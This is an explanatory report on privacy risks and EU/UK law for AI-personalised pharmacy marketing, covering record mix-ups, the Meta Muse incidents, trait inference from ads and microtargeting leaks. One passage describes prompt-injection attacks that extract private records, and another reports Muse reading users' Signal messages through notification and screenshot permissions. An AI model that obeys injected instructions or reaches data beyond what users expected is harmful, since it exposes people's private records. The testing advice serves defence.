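A system that uses retrieval can leak a record that no model was trained on. Retrieval software often looks for stored text that is similar in meaning to a request. If someone asks about "Dana's foot cream", the closest match may belong to another Dana, or to a member who wrote a longer complaint about the same cream. The software therefore has to restrict the search to the right Dana's card number before it compares text.

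Mix-ups can also happen outside the search. A cache, which stores recent results to save time, might return one member's profile to the next visitor. In March 2023, OpenAI confirmed that a bug in its caching software had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Instructing the model to protect privacy wouldn't have helped, because the bug was in ordinary software.

To test for mix-ups, the chain could create 50 fake members and put a different made-up word in each one's record, such as "velmora" in Orla's purchase notes. It would then generate emails for all of them at the same time and search each email for the others' words. It should search the prompts too, because a model may receive the wrong record without using it in the email. Some fake members should share a first name, and the chain should delete one member halfway through to see whether the deleted record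 still appears.

If customers can chat with the system, the tester also needs to try to trick it. Du and colleagues describe attacks that extract text from private data stores, including prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that override the developer's. A tester signed in as Orla should ask for other members' purchases in many ways. The safest design never gives the model access to those purchases, so even a successful trick returns only Orla's own.

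A larger test can detect rarer mix-ups. If 3,000 test emails contain no mix-ups, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. In a weekly mailing to 200,000 people, that could still mean up to 200 mix-ups each week. Automated searches for made-up words make it practical to test hundreds of thousands of emails.

### What is known about Meta's Muse

Anyone testing personalised emails will have to ask whether private details that a recipient doesn't recognise came from another person's record or the model made them up. Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026 to carry out tasks in people's apps and on their computers, has raised the same question, although it isn't an advertising product.

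Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees for the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One employee had been using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it gave him balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse and feared that the balances were someone else's. Other employees received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

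Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, or details the model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, repeats a Meta AI team member's explanation to colleagues that built-in prompts, designed to engage people between sessions, seemed to be making Muse hallucinate. Ma also writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but doesn't say who confirmed this, and Reuters reported no independent check.

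Meta's explanation is plausible, since language models often make up precise numbers. The company could check it by looking for an account with those balances and examining what Muse had received before it wrote the message, but outsiders can't do either. Planting fake customer accounts beforehand would have made the question easier to settle, because a balance found only in one of those accounts could hardly appear in another person's chat by chance.

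There is better evidence that Muse can read private messages in ways its users don't expect. An employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters then worked with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce the access. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used accessibility and screenshot tools. Meta said that Muse can reach other apps only with permissions that users explicitly grant. The test shows that Muse could read messages on the user's own devices, not that it would send them to a stranger.

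A separate problem did expose conversations to outsiders. Meta suspended Muse's chat-sharing feature in October after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents, according to *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026).

On 23 November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse, Meta's AI agent. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) reports that his office has demanded records on how Muse collects data, builds profiles of people who don't use it, and verifies ages. Meta has 30 days to respond. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) adds that Knudsen will examine whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws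 by failing to keep the product secure, and that his announcement didn't name the other states.

The demand is a request for evidence, not a finding that Meta broke the law. The radio station's report also connects the bank balances to shared chat links, but according to Reuters, the employee received them in an unprompted message. As of early December 2026, no public evidence confirms or rules out that Muse gave one user another user's real balance.

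### Guessing traits from the ads someone sees

Ads can reveal information about the people who see them, even if the model and the database work perfectly. A platform shows each person the ads they seem most likely to respond to, so the ads partly reflect what the platform has inferred about that person. *When Ads Become Profiles* tests whether a language model can recover that information from the ads alone.

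The researchers used ads that Australian Facebook users donated through a browser plugin between 2021 and 2023. After filtering, they had 435,314 ad impressions (single appearances of an ad) from 891 people. The volunteers also gave their gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred political party, so the researchers could check the model's guesses.

The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, in three stages. It first described each ad's picture and text, along with its product category and any brands. It then read these descriptions one browsing session at a time, guessed the six traits, and summarised its reasons. Finally, it read all the summaries for each person and made an overall guess. The researchers didn't train it on any of the volunteers' answers.

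The table gives the results for a version that also received some background on Australia. The researchers' own baseline always guessed the most common group in the Australian population. The third column shows the score for always guessing the most common group among the volunteers, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Trait | Commonest group in the population | Commonest group among the volunteers | Model |
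|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.5% | 63.5% | 76.4% |
| Age (seven groups) | 20.8% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Education | 21.8% | 42.0% | 44.4% |
| Employment | 56.7% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Party | 3.1% | 37.2% | 41.6% |
| Income | 9.3% | 16.5% | 9.0% |

The volunteers were far from typical Australians. Most were men, more than three-quarters had degrees, and over a third preferred the Greens. The model guessed their preferred party correctly 41.6% of the time, while someone who always guessed Labor would have been right 37.2% of the time without seeing any ads. The model's result looks much stronger against a baseline that always guessed the Liberal–National Coalition, which was right about 3% of the time because only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred the Coalition.

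Age is the most convincing result, because the model was right about twice as often as either baseline. On average, its guesses were less than one age group off. For gender, it also did clearly better than always guessing the volunteers' most common group. The gains were about six percentage points for employment, four for party and two for education. With fewer than 900 people, the education gain could easily be chance. For exact income, the model did worse than always guessing the most common bracket.

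Accuracy alone slightly understates the model's performance, because always guessing Labor would never identify a Greens voter. The researchers also calculated an F1 score that gives every group equal weight. The model scored 0.26 for party, while always guessing Labor would have scored about 0.11. The ads therefore contained some information about politics, but not enough to be confident about any one person.

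Guesses from a single session were weaker. The model identified gender correctly in 59% of the 63,864 sessions and party in 35%. Changing the order of the ads within a session made almost no difference, which suggests that the guesses depended on which ads appeared.

The researchers also compared six models with six people on 100 sessions. The people identified gender correctly 73.7% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% and GPT-5 76%. For party, the people scored 25% and the best model 32%. The researchers had chosen these sessions to match the make-up of the volunteers, so always guessing Labor would probably have beaten both. The people saw the original images while the models read descriptions of them, so the comparison wasn't quite equal.

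The low cost is more worrying than the accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions for about 18 cents in a little over two minutes. A person needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. Newer models may also be more accurate, since GPT-5 was much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at guessing gender.

All the volunteers used Facebook on desktop computers, and the ads date from 2021 to 2023, so the results may not apply to phones or to ads in chat assistants. The study also didn't try to identify health conditions, which a pharmacy's ads might reveal more directly than a mixture of car, holiday and charity ads reveals someone's politics.

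### How a browser extension could collect the ads

An attacker must see someone's ads before guessing anything from them. The researchers suggest that a browser extension, a small program that adds features to a browser, could collect the ads. Many extensions, such as coupon finders, ad blockers and translators, need permission to read the pages a person visits. One that could read Facebook pages could also copy the ads and send them to the extension's owner.

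The copying would happen on the person's own computer, so the extension wouldn't need their password or access to Meta's database, and Meta might not notice. The extension also wouldn't need the sensitive targeting categories that Meta removed in 2022, including health causes, political beliefs and sexual orientation. Even without those categories, Meta's system may still learn that certain people respond to certain ads.

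The researchers describe this as a possible attack and don't report finding an extension that does it. An extension that can read every page could also steal more revealing data, such as emails. But guessing things about people from their ads might attract less attention than copying their messages or browsing histories. People can reduce the risk by removing extensions they don't use and limiting the others to the sites where they need them.

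### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known story about a revealing ad comes from Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, which the New York Times Magazine published in 2012. Duhigg reported that Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, had found about 25 products that together helped predict whether a shopper was pregnant. The article also described a man who complained to a Target shop near Minneapolis because his daughter, still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cots. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said his daughter was pregnant.

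Duhigg attributed the story to an employee who had taken part in the conversation. He didn't name the family or the manager, and nobody has publicly confirmed the account since. Target told him his statements contained inaccurate information but declined to correct them point by point. The story may still be true, since a family in that position would have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Even if the conversation took place, it doesn't show that Target's model had identified the daughter. Retailers send baby coupons to many people who aren't pregnant, and the family might have received an ordinary mailing. A newspaper is much more likely to hear about the one father who had to apologise than about the people who threw away irrelevant coupons. Outsiders could judge the model's accuracy only if Target had published how many women it flagged and how many of them were pregnant.

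The general idea is still plausible, since recent pregnancy was the trait the language model detected best in the Amazon purchases. The story is a useful example of how a mailing could reveal a pregnancy, but it is not proof that Target's model did so.

Duhigg's article also reported that when customers found the offers unsettling, Target mixed baby products with unrelated ones, such as lawnmowers, so that the coupons looked random. This makes a mailing less revealing if the customer's parent picks it up, but it also hides from the customer that Target has made a prediction about her.

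### What an email tells the rest of the household

Suppose Dana and her husband share a tablet that shows new emails on its lock screen. If a subject line mentioned diabetes, he would learn about it without opening the email. Even with a neutral subject line, he could learn something from the products if he read the email.

What he learns also depends on who else gets the email. If all 200,000 members receive the same three offers, he learns nothing about Dana from the one for foot cream. If the chain instead sent an offer for diabetic socks only to members whom its model flags at the middle cut-off in the earlier illustrative example, the offer would reach 16,800 people, 7,800 of whom have diabetes. Someone who knew how the chain chose the recipients could raise their estimate that Dana has diabetes from 10% to 46% after seeing one email.

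Dana's husband won't know those numbers, but he may notice that his own emails never mention the socks. If the model flagged her wrongly, she might then have to explain that she doesn't have an illness.

The chain can test its wording by showing volunteers an email, but not the customer's record, and asking what they can tell about the recipient. Half the volunteers should see an email written for a member with a condition, and the other half an email written for a member without it. If they can tell which kind they saw, the email reveals something about the condition. The chain should also show them the subject line and preview text without the rest of the email, because a bystander may see nothing else, and then a full month of emails together.

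A language model can do a first check of every email, but people should read a sample. A model that checks for disease names may pass an email about "caring for feet that don't always feel the heat", which many people with diabetes would recognise. The segment emails already include all three offers, so only the subject line still needs to be made the same for everyone. Customers who want condition-specific emails could ask for them and choose how openly the subject line describes each email.

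### What a click tells the advertiser

As with ads in ChatGPT, an advertiser can learn something about whoever clicks an ad from a label in its link, and may be able to attach that information to a name. Suppose the pharmacy buys an ad for new parents aged 25 to 34 and labels its link "new-parents". A woman clicks the ad, orders a box of plasters from the pharmacy's website, and gives her name and address for delivery. The pharmacy can now store "probably a new parent" next to her name, although she bought nothing for a baby and the platform never identified her.

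The conclusion could be wrong, because some platforms show ads to people outside the audience an advertiser selected, and someone may have forwarded her the link. But as with the diabetes flags, a false label can still do harm.

Aleksandra Korolova described this kind of leak on Facebook in 2010, in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*. She also showed that an advertiser could learn about a person without a click. She created ads that were identical except for one targeting option, such as age or sexual orientation, and added enough known details to the targeting to single out one person. An advertiser needed only Facebook's ordinary campaign reports to see which ad was viewed and infer which option matched that person's profile, even if the person had hidden it from other users.

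After Korolova reported the problem, Facebook began requiring an audience of about 20 people. She pointed out that someone could get around this by creating fake accounts with matching details. Facebook later stopped showing exact estimates for small audiences.

In *Unique on Facebook*, José González-Cabañas and colleagues (2021) showed that an advertiser could show an ad to only one person. They estimated that a user's four rarest interests, or 22 chosen at random, would single out that user among everyone on Facebook with 90% probability. They ran 21 ad campaigns aimed at three of the researchers, and nine reached only the intended person. Facebook objected that advertisers can't see the interests it has linked to someone unless that person shares them. This makes the attack harder for a stranger, but a retailer with years of purchase records might guess many of a customer's interests.

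The pharmacy can test for this by clicking on each of its ads and recording the data that arrives with the visitor. If a link contains any label the pharmacy would not be willing to write in the customer's file, it should use one link for several audiences and measure them together. It should also check whether staff can see both the campaign and the order number in its analytics reports.

### Why a minimum audience size isn't enough

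A minimum group size makes it harder to aim an ad at one person, because a single reported view could have come from anyone in the group. An advertiser learns much less from a total for 25,000 people, the size OpenAI requires for including customers from an uploaded list, than from a total for 20. But group size alone doesn't protect people in three situations.

Everyone in a large group may share the same sensitive trait. If all 30,000 people on a list have diabetes, anyone who clicks on an ad shown only to that list probably has diabetes, and adding another 30,000 people with diabetes wouldn't change that.

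Second, an ad aimed at a large list may reach only a few people. If most of the accounts are fake or inactive, nearly all the views come from the few active users. The audience can also shrink to a few people if a platform checks the size of an uploaded list but then lets the advertiser narrow it by age, place and language. A platform should therefore count active people after applying every filter.

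Third, an advertiser can compare two large groups. Suppose one campaign targets 30,000 people including Dana, another targets the same people without her, and the reports show 412 and 411 views. If nothing else changed, the extra view was Dana's. In practice, people go online at different times and different ads win the auctions, so one comparison would prove little. Repeated comparisons could reveal more, especially if the other accounts rarely see ads.

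Platforms can make such comparisons harder by rounding totals, blocking nearly identical audiences, or adding noise to reports. These methods can't hide what a click reveals, because the advertiser sees the visitor arrive on its own website. To prevent that leak, the pharmacy has to avoid building an audience around a trait it shouldn't know.

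## Checking a campaign against European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, settles most legal questions about a personalised campaign. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's central rules. Other EU laws add rules for cookies, platforms and AI. Suppose the pharmacy chain operates in an EU country and wants to check three plans: sending emails written for each customer segment, sending emails written from each member's record, and uploading a customer list to an advertising platform.

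| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule for ads | Covers the pharmacy's own emails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any company that uses personal data | A legal basis for every use, and stricter rules for special category data | Yes |
| ePrivacy Directive | Anyone who sends marketing emails, or stores or reads data on a person's device | Consent, with some exceptions | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small businesses | No ads based on profiling that uses special category data, and none based on profiling known minors | No |
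| Digital Markets Act | The largest platforms, which the European Commission names as "gatekeepers" | Consent before combining data across services | No |
| AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Yes |

### Whether the data is personal

The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so Dana's card number is personal data even though it doesn't contain her name. Data is pseudonymous if linking it to a person requires separate information, such as the chain's list of card numbers and names. The GDPR still applies if the chain takes Dana's name out of the prompt, because the chain still has to know which customer the email is for.

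It is harder to say whether a nameless prompt is personal data for the model's provider, which doesn't have the list. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the writers that it might do so. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it, because some holders may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the writers, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

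The pharmacy therefore has to tell members that a model provider will receive their data, even if the provider couldn't identify Dana. The ruling may help the provider argue that a basket without a name isn't personal data for the provider. That argument is weaker for searches, since people sometimes type in their own names, streets or doctors. The ruling doesn't support the same argument for an uploaded customer list, because the platform matches the hashes to its own users.

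Descriptions that a model writes about people are personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. "Likely type 2 diabetes" is an assessment of Dana, so she can ask for a copy and have it corrected if it is wrong. A fine-tuned model may itself count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. The pharmacy's tests with fake records would be useful evidence of how large that chance is.

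The prompts for segment emails contain no personal data, but sorting members into the segments is "profiling". *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the GDPR's definition of profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, interests or economic situation. The chain therefore needs a legal basis for the sorting.

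### Consent or legitimate interest

Advertisers mostly use two of the GDPR's six legal bases, consent and legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the customer's rights and interests don't outweigh it. Advertisers often point out that the GDPR's introduction names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. That helps with the first requirement, but the company must still meet the other two.

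*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) shows how an advertiser can fail to justify using personal data without consent. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining people's Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless they agreed. Meta argued that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The EU Court of Justice held that this justification applies only where a company couldn't provide the main part of the service without the data, and it doubted that personalised content met that standard. On legitimate interest, the Court found that users could not reasonably expect Facebook to use their data for personalised ads without consent, even though the service was free. Their rights therefore outweighed Meta's interest in funding the service through those ads.

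The pharmacy's position is better than Meta's in some respects. Someone who joins a loyalty scheme probably expects offers based on what she bought there, and the data comes from one company. Legitimate interest is a plausible basis for a segment such as "Responds to discounts". It is a weaker basis for putting every basket and search into a prompt. If the chain's own trial shows that ads based on segments sell almost as much, the chain would struggle to show that it needed the extra data.

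Sending a customer list to a platform is harder to justify. In a 2024 case about the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' details to sponsors, the Court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but noted that asking members first would have been less intrusive. In 2018 a Bavarian appeals court upheld an order requiring an online shop to delete a Facebook custom audience built from customers' hashed email addresses without their consent. The Bavarian court applied German law from before the GDPR, but a cautious company would still ask for consent before uploading a list.

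Marketing emails must also satisfy the ePrivacy Directive. A company generally needs consent to send them, but it can email customers about its own similar products if it obtained their addresses through a sale and lets them easily refuse, both when it collects the address and in every message. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), the Court held that a company using this exception doesn't need a separate GDPR basis for sending the email. The case concerned an ordinary newsletter, so the pharmacy shouldn't assume that the exception also covers building a profile to decide what the email says.

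### How much history a company can use

Even with a valid legal basis, a company may not use all the personal data it holds. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook showed him ads aimed at gay people although he hadn't put his sexual orientation in his profile. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court ruled that, to target ads, a company may not combine and analyse all the personal data it has obtained without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling rests on data minimisation, the GDPR's rule that a company should use no more data than its purpose requires. This rule applies whether or not the customer has consented.

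The Court did not set a number of days and left national courts to judge what is proportionate. The pharmacy should be able to explain why it uses 90 days of purchases rather than 30, and why it includes searches in the profile. Its idea of fine-tuning a model on two years of baskets, searches and emails would be hard to defend unless a trial showed that the older data improved results.

### When a profile reveals someone's health

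Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of special category data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. CIPL (2026), a think tank with corporate members, attributes the ban to the data's "intrinsic sensitivity". Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. For advertising, the only realistic exception is explicit consent, such as a box that Dana ticks next to the words "Use my purchases to send me offers related to diabetes". Whether a campaign needs that consent therefore depends on whether a shopping basket with no mention of an illness counts as health data.

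In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that data from which someone can deduce a protected fact gets the same protection as data that states it. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't special category data, but a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

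*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* extended this reasoning to advertising data. Visits to a website about a health condition can be special category data if they allow someone to learn about a person's health, even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. In the pharmacy's illustrative model, 72% of the members flagged for diabetes didn't have it, but the chain couldn't use those errors as a defence. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. A company also can't treat sensitive data as public just because the person once mentioned the subject. Schrems had referred to his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this didn't allow Meta to use other data about it.

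The ruling closest to the pharmacy is *Lindenapotheke* (2024), about a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the order details as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. The Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser, had thought such orders allowed only hypothetical conclusions about a customer's health.

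Dana's search for "metformin upset stomach" almost certainly falls under this case law, and so would a purchase of any pharmacy-only medicine. Foot cream and seamless socks are less clear, because healthy people buy both. But the case law clearly applies once the chain labels her "likely type 2 diabetes". Under the EDPB's guidelines on targeting social media users, putting people in a sensitive category also counts as using special category data, whether or not the label is true.

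Companies object that a broad reading would make most retail data sensitive, since someone can deduce something from almost any purchase. For example, buying kosher food may suggest a religion, and buying a wheelchair ramp may suggest a disability. The objection has merit, and the Court has not said how likely a deduction must be. But the Court has declined to limit the rule to companies that intend to make the deduction. The safer course for the pharmacy is to keep medicines, health searches and condition-related labels out of its targeting unless a member explicitly agrees.

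### Objections and automated decisions

A company that relies on legitimate interest can sometimes reject a customer's objection by showing compelling reasons to continue, but not when the objection is to direct marketing. If Dana objects, the chain must stop sending her marketing and any profiling connected with it must also stop. An unsubscribe link that only removes her from the mailing list isn't enough if the chain keeps updating her profile to target ads elsewhere. The chain should link her objection to the segment labels and to any list it has uploaded.

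Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Choosing whether to show someone an ad for foot cream or vitamin D does not affect them nearly that much. Under regulators' guidelines on profiling, most targeted ads fall outside the rule, but factors such as intrusive tracking or exploiting a known weakness could bring an ad within it. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulty who repeatedly sees ads for high-interest loans and gets further into debt.

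A score can count as a decision even if another company acts on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a German credit agency's score was an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. If the pharmacy sold a diabetes score to an insurer that used it to refuse cover, the pharmacy could no longer describe the score as just marketing.

### Pixels and links

The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box doesn't give valid consent for cookies. A pharmacy can set a cookie to remember what is in a basket without asking, but it needs consent for a measurement pixel used to credit a sale to an ad.

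The EDPB's 2024 guidelines also apply the rule to tracking pixels in emails and to links with tracking codes, though advertising groups argued in the consultation that this was too broad. If regulators follow the EDPB, the chain needs consent to record whether Dana opened an email, even if it can send the email without consent. Instead of tracking opens, it can compare segments by total sales.

Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU* reports that OpenAI added consent controls to its pixel before bringing ads to the EU. A shop still has to delay the pixel's script until the visitor agrees.

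### Extra rules for platforms

If the pharmacy buys an ad on Instagram or TikTok, the Digital Services Act limits what the platform may do. Inside Privacy notes that platforms must label personalised ads and disclose who is behind them and how they were targeted. They also may not show ads based on profiling that uses special category data, or show ads based on any profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Unlike the GDPR, the Act makes no exception for consent, so a platform couldn't show Dana ads based on a diabetes profile even if she agreed to them.

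These bans apply to providers of online platforms. The EDPB's draft guidelines on the Act confirm this in a passage that Zard, Goga and colleagues quote in their response. An online platform stores content for its users and shares it with the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. The pharmacy's newsletter and its ordinary shop are not platforms. It is less clear whether chat assistants are, because an assistant normally shows its answer only to the person who asked.

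The Digital Markets Act applies to far fewer companies. The Commission named six gatekeepers in September 2023 (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and added Booking in 2024. A gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from other companies. It also needs consent to use personal data for online advertising when the data comes from websites that rely on its services, such as shops that use its tracking pixel.

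The Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule in April 2025. Meta had made EU users choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram and letting it combine their data for ads. The Commission found that Meta also had to offer them an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta later agreed to provide one with less personalised ads from January 2026.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

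Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers AI that exploits age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to the Act's introduction, common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

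An email that persuades Dana to buy a €6 tube of foot cream falls far short of that threshold. A chatbot might cross it by detecting that she was frightened about her numb feet, falsely telling her that a supplement would cure the problem, and leading her to stop taking her medicine. Ordinary consumer law would prohibit the false claim even if it caused no significant harm, so in practice it restricts pharmacy advertising more than the AI Act does. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the simplification measures Parliament approved in June 2026 keep the Act's main provisions.

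### OpenAI's legal bases in Europe

OpenAI's plans for Europe changed several times in 2026. Its June privacy policy listed no advertising purpose, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. In a separate ads policy, updated on 2 June, the company stated that it would show ads only to people who had opted in and would rely on consent rather than legitimate interest, as Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports. Twelve weeks later, on 24 August, a new privacy policy gave users of the Free and Go plans three options:

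| Option | Data used to choose ads | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, reactions to earlier ads, information from advertisers | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interest |
| Free without ads, with additional limits | None | Not needed |

This policy is compatible with OpenAI's help page, which says that personalised ads aren't initially available in the European Economic Area. The policy describes the use of past chats "where ads personalisation is available and 'on'" and applies the consent basis "when we ask for it", so it sets the terms for a feature that OpenAI hasn't yet launched there. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that people in the area get generic ads until OpenAI asks them about personalisation.

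Reports that ChatGPT doesn't use earlier chats for advertising in Europe are right about generic ads but wrong about the personalised option (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). OpenAI's policy also covers information it receives from advertisers, such as purchases. Using this information to show someone more relevant ads falls under consent, while using it to measure and report how ads perform falls under legitimate interest.

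Cornelißen notes that no regulator or court has ruled on these choices. There is a good case for using legitimate interest for generic ads, because they use much less data than Meta combined in the Bundeskartellamt case, and people can more easily expect an ad related to the question they have just typed. In a 2024 opinion on services that make users choose between paying and being tracked, the EDPB encouraged large platforms to offer a free version with less intrusive ads, such as contextual ones. OpenAI's generic option looks much like such a version.

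The main difficulty is the content of the chats. A question about metformin is health data, and legitimate interest can't justify using it for advertising. OpenAI bars ads near health conversations, but its system has to analyse a conversation to determine whether it concerns health. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this check protects the user and isn't advertising, but the argument works only if the check rarely misses a health conversation.

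The policy also lists a right to object to direct marketing and to anything based on legitimate interest. If generic ads count as direct marketing, OpenAI would have to stop showing them to anyone who objects. It already offers a free version without ads but with tighter usage limits, and nobody has tested whether it may impose those limits on users for exercising what could be a legal right. The Irish Data Protection Commission would normally lead an investigation, because OpenAI Ireland is responsible for users' data in the EEA.

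### The United Kingdom and the Council of Europe

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds direct marketing to the text of the law as an example of a legitimate interest. It also allows more automated decisions, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use special category data. It raises the maximum fine for breaking the cookie and email rules to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

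UK courts may consider judgments that the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, including those on Meta, the Lithuanian declarations and the SRB, but they don't have to follow them. The ICO's guidance on inferences is somewhat narrower than the Court's approach. Under the guidance, whether an inference counts as health data depends on how certain it is, and whether the company means to draw it or to treat someone differently because of it. A diabetes label therefore counts, but a basket with foot cream in it doesn't. The Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act don't protect customers in the UK. OpenAI's European policy does cover them, including its promise to ask for consent before personalising ads.

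The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states including the UK, issued a non-binding recommendation on profiling in 2021. It includes machine learning in its definition of profiling and asks governments to ensure that people can learn about their profiles and object to them. It adds little for a company that already follows the GDPR.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. None of its GDPR or cookie changes was law in early December 2026. The Commission wanted to redefine personal data so that information wouldn't be personal for one company merely because another could identify the person, which would have taken the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* further. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised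 GDPR definition*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that a definition should set out what personal data is, not what it isn't.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added a clause on pseudonymisation. The Council says this clause, Article 29a, would have the EDPB give an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying someone. A pharmacy could then check its prompts against official criteria rather than work out its own.

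The Commission had proposed that people set their cookie choice once, for example in their browser, and that websites respect it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council rejected this idea and prefers to add audience measurement and device security to the list of uses that need no consent. Websites might then be able to count visitors without a consent banner, but a pixel that sends purchases to an ad platform would probably still need consent. Once someone had accepted or refused, companies would also have to wait four months before asking again.

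Critics disagree about the direction of the reform. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission's proposal weakens long-standing protections. The digital-rights group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the Council's removal of the new definition and of the planned changes to the rule on automated decisions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's draft gave more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, adds that industry also finds the wider programme too slow.

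The Council can't negotiate a final text until the European Parliament has a position. In *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as far apart. Rudl expected a position in February 2027. That now looks optimistic, because *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December update from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks after a split in the largest group, the centre-right EPP. The pharmacy should plan on the current rules.

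### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents the act as a way to tackle unfair online practices. The act matters more to the pharmacy than the Omnibus does. Article 12 of the act would ban traders from targeting ads through profiling that uses special category data, or through profiling of anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would in substance extend the Digital Services Act's bans to businesses that aren't online platforms.

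If the new ban, like the existing one, makes no exception for consent, the pharmacy couldn't use a diabetes profile to choose Dana's ads even with her explicit agreement. It might still be able to run a diabetes newsletter that any member could join, since it doesn't need a profile to send everyone on the list the same email. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, but the chain would usually know because it already has members' years of birth.

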